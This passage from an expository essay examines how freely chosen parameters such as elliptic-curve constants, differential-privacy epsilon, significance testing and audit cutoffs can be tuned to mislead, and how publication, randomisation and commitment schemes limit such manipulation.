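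If a flaw affects a fraction f of curves and the designer can choose among N of them, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives this formula, which treats the curves as independent. For a flaw in one curve in a million, it gives:

| What the public demands | Curves to choose from | Chance that one is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients derived from a famous number | about 1,000,000 | 65% |
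| The smallest coefficients that pass the tests | 294,912 | 26% |
| The fastest curve that passes the tests | fewer than 960 | less than 0.1% |

Even when a rule requires the smallest coefficients, the designer can still argue for different security levels, prime sizes, curve shapes and definitions of "smallest". Requiring the fastest curve leaves much less room, because a critic can measure speed and propose a faster curve. Bernstein and colleagues know of no rule that leaves only one curve. They do not claim that anyone has manipulated a standard in this way.

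A justification also protects people only if someone checks it. The German consortium Brainpool published a procedure for deriving its curves from the digits of e, so that nobody would have to trust unexplained numbers. When Bernstein and colleagues ran the procedure, it produced none of Brainpool's standard curves below 512 bits. A later Brainpool document describes a slightly different procedure that does produce them. Bernstein and colleagues found no earlier public mention of the mismatch, which suggests that few people, if any, had tried to reproduce the curves.

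### Adjusting ε until the statistics are good enough

Organisations that publish statistics about people face a more ordinary temptation. Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset by adding random noise to the results. It has a free parameter that researchers call ε, which has nothing to do with the radius of a certified classifier. An analysis M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

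Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ eᵋ × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever taken an illegal drug. Each person's phone sends the true answer with probability eᵋ/(1 + eᵋ) and the opposite answer otherwise, which satisfies ε-differential privacy exactly. Researchers know the error rate, so they can correct the total.

With ε = 1, the phone sends the truth 73% of the time. If an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that an applicant has taken the drug, a "yes" from the phone should raise that to 23%. With ε = 10, the phone sends a false answer about once in 22,000 times, and a "yes" should raise the employer's estimate from 10% to 99.96%. The theorem is true at both settings, but at ε = 10 it offers the applicant almost no protection.

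A larger ε means less noise, so people who want accurate statistics have a motive to raise it. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, observed that developers often chose large values to get acceptable performance, with little understanding of the effect on privacy. For *Differential Privacy in Practice*, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) interviewed 11 people at the seven organisations they knew to be using differential privacy in 2016. One organisation had a total ε of 0.1, which the interviewee called "an arbitrary choice", and another was considering 1, 2 or 4 per year. Some chose ε to match the accuracy of an earlier system or tried values in simulations until the results were useful enough. Only one approach put privacy first, by working out what an attacker could do and setting ε accordingly.

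Later systems have used much higher values. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) describes one whose ε rose from 12.2 to 18.19 in the final version. The US Census Bureau reported 19.61 for its 2020 census. Taken alone, that figure would allow the probability of a result to change by a factor of more than 300 million.

The census figure of 19.61 exaggerates the danger, however, because the Bureau proved its guarantee in a different form, and converting it to a single ε made it look much weaker. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) goes back to the original guarantee. It considers an attacker who is trying to tell which of two versions of one person's record is in the data and accepts a 1% false-alarm rate. The original guarantee limits this attacker as much as an ordinary ε of 4.25 would, which means a success rate of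 at most about 70%. An ε of 19.61 alone would put the limit at practically 100%. For false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%, the equivalent values of ε are 2.94 and 3.18.

A reported ε can also make protection look stronger than it is. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a film service that protects each viewing separately instead of a customer's whole history. If ε is 1 for each film, a customer who has watched ten films has a guarantee of only ε = 10 for the whole history. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) also warns that ε means little unless you know what it covers.

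Experts disagree on a limit. Those interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) mentioned values from 0.001 to 20. One said anything above 10 is "basically no privacy", while another thought 20 might be acceptable for data with many variables. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating artificial data, calls values up to 1 strong and values up to 10 reasonable. It also says that good results at such low values are not yet practical for large models trained on complex text or images.

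NIST's current guidance is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025). According to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), the guidance offers only loose starting points: an ε of 0.1 generally gives strong protection, and values below 1 are reasonable. Many systems use values between 1 and 20, but those near 20 do not always protect people in practice. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the guidelines, said in NIST's announcement that there is "no simple answer" to balancing privacy with usefulness.

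Dwork and colleagues proposed that organisations publish their values in an Epsilon Registry, along with what each value covers and how they chose it. Customers and regulators could then compare systems, and firms would have a reason to compete on privacy. The OpenDP project has since built one, and its prototype contained 21 deployments, according to *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*. *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (Howarth, February 2026) describes a plan for NIST to host a registry from about August. Its editors would check that entries are complete but not judge how good the protection is.

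Scientists face the same temptation when they want a result to pass the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05. A drug that does nothing has a 5% chance of passing one such test. If a researcher tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best one, the chance that it passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, by the same calculation as for the flawed curves. Readers who see only the successful analysis will believe the chance of a false alarm was 5%.

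Raising ε does not mislead in this way if the organisation publishes the new value, because the theorem holds for whatever ε the program used. But searching for a good value can leak information. Suppose an analyst runs a study on the real data with ε = 1, finds the results too noisy, tries again with 2 and then with 4, and publishes only the last version. Because the decision to continue depended on the earlier results, the analyst can guarantee only ε = 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 by the standard calculation. The analyst could have avoided this by testing the values on invented data.

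### When to hide a cutoff

Dwork and colleagues suggest that companies may say little about their defences because they believe secrecy makes attacks harder. Keeping ε secret adds no protection, because the definition of differential privacy sets no limit on what the attacker knows. An attacker who learns ε is still subject to the same bound. Only the noise has to stay secret. In general, a designer can safely publish a cutoff after proving that the guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the cutoff.

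However, a known cutoff can be exploited when it separates checked cases from unchecked ones. Suppose a company's payments are spread evenly between €0 and €20,000, and its auditors have time to review half of them. If they review everything above €10,000, an employee who knows this can steal just under €10,000 with no risk of review. The "evil" decision problems for modal UDT exploit a known value of n in a similar way.

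Now suppose the auditors draw a new secret cutoff for each payment, with every value from €0 to €20,000 equally likely. They still review half of all payments on average, but a payment of x euros now has an x/20,000 chance of review. If a thief who is caught loses the money and pays a €10,000 fine, the expected gain from stealing x is

x(1 − x/20,000) − 10,000(x/20,000) = x/2 − x²/20,000.

The thief's expected gain is highest at x = €5,000, where it is €1,250. Randomising the cutoff has reduced the thief's best expected gain by almost 90% without any extra work for the auditors. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. It works because the thief has to act before learning the cutoff, and so can't reliably choose an amount just below it. The auditors can even announce how they draw the cutoffs, as long as they keep each draw secret until the payment has gone through.

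Keeping a fixed cutoff secret is a weaker defence. An employee who can see which payments the auditors review could halve the range of possible cutoffs with each harmless test payment. Fifteen payments would be enough to find the cutoff to within a euro. Cullen and colleagues advise showing certificates for image classifiers only to trusted users, which carries a similar risk if attackers can probe the classifier themselves.

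The fixed cutoff caught every theft above €10,000, whereas the random one misses a quarter of thefts of €15,000. That may be acceptable when the losses are modest and a fine deters people. Randomising would be a poor choice if a single large theft could ruin the company, or if the thief did not care about being caught.

Outsiders also find it harder to check a random or secret rule. If the auditors let a manager's €15,000 payment through, nobody else can tell whether they drew a high cutoff or did a friend a favour. The auditors can largely solve this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each cutoff in advance and revealing the cutoff later, so that anyone can check that the two match. They would have to mix a long random number into each fingerprint, or the thief could compute the fingerprints of all 20,000 whole-euro cutoffs and see which matched. Even then, outsiders would know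 only that the auditors had not changed a cutoff afterwards. They would need to see many revealed cutoffs to judge whether the draws were random.

### Taking the choice out of one person's hands

Registering an analysis before seeing the data stops a researcher from trying 20 versions and reporting the best, or at least lets readers see that this happened. But fixing a value in advance does not protect against a designer who already knows which values are weak. For example, publishing P and Q in a draft standard two years before NIST adopted Dual EC did not protect its users.

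It can also be hard to prove that someone fixed a value in advance. Bernstein and colleagues could have generated a few curves, noticed an amusing string in one of them and pretended that it had been their target. They therefore published two curves, generated by different procedures, that both contain the string BADA55.

Public justification is more useful against a dishonest designer, but it becomes less useful the more values the designer could have justified equally well. People are bad at estimating that number. According to Bernstein and colleagues, those who see a single procedure usually think of only a few ways to vary it and find it inconceivable that there could be a million. A critic should therefore ask for the alternatives as well as the reasons, and try to justify a different value just as well.

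Showing results across a range prevents the analyst from picking only the most flattering one. A single ε for the census was misleading, while the equivalent values at three false-alarm rates give readers a fair idea of the protection. But whoever prepares the report still chooses the endpoints of the range. A range also doesn't help when everyone has to use the same value, as with an elliptic curve.

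The most demanding test of a claim is to let someone who disputes it choose the value. A uniform guarantee passes automatically because it holds for every value. The same test works for claims about how easy it is to cheat. Bernstein and colleagues offered to let a third party name a prime number, and then to find a curve with a property that depended on that number and that only one curve in 4,096 would have. They could not have prepared the curve beforehand because they would not have known the number.

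Dual EC users who distrusted the NSA could have generated their own P and Q. NIST added instructions for doing so but advised against it, and refused to certify products that used other points.

An opponent may also want a bad value. A privacy campaigner who could set ε for a census might choose 0.001 and make the statistics useless. If any value in a range would do, the two sides can choose one at random together. Each writes down a secret number from 0 to 99 and gives the other a sealed copy. They then open the copies, add the numbers and keep the last two digits. If either side picked its number at random, the result is random whatever the other did. With much larger numbers and an agreed way of turning the result into a point on the curve, the same method could produce a Q for which neither side knows d. The method is no use for setting ε or the cart's look-ahead, because some values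 of those are better than others.
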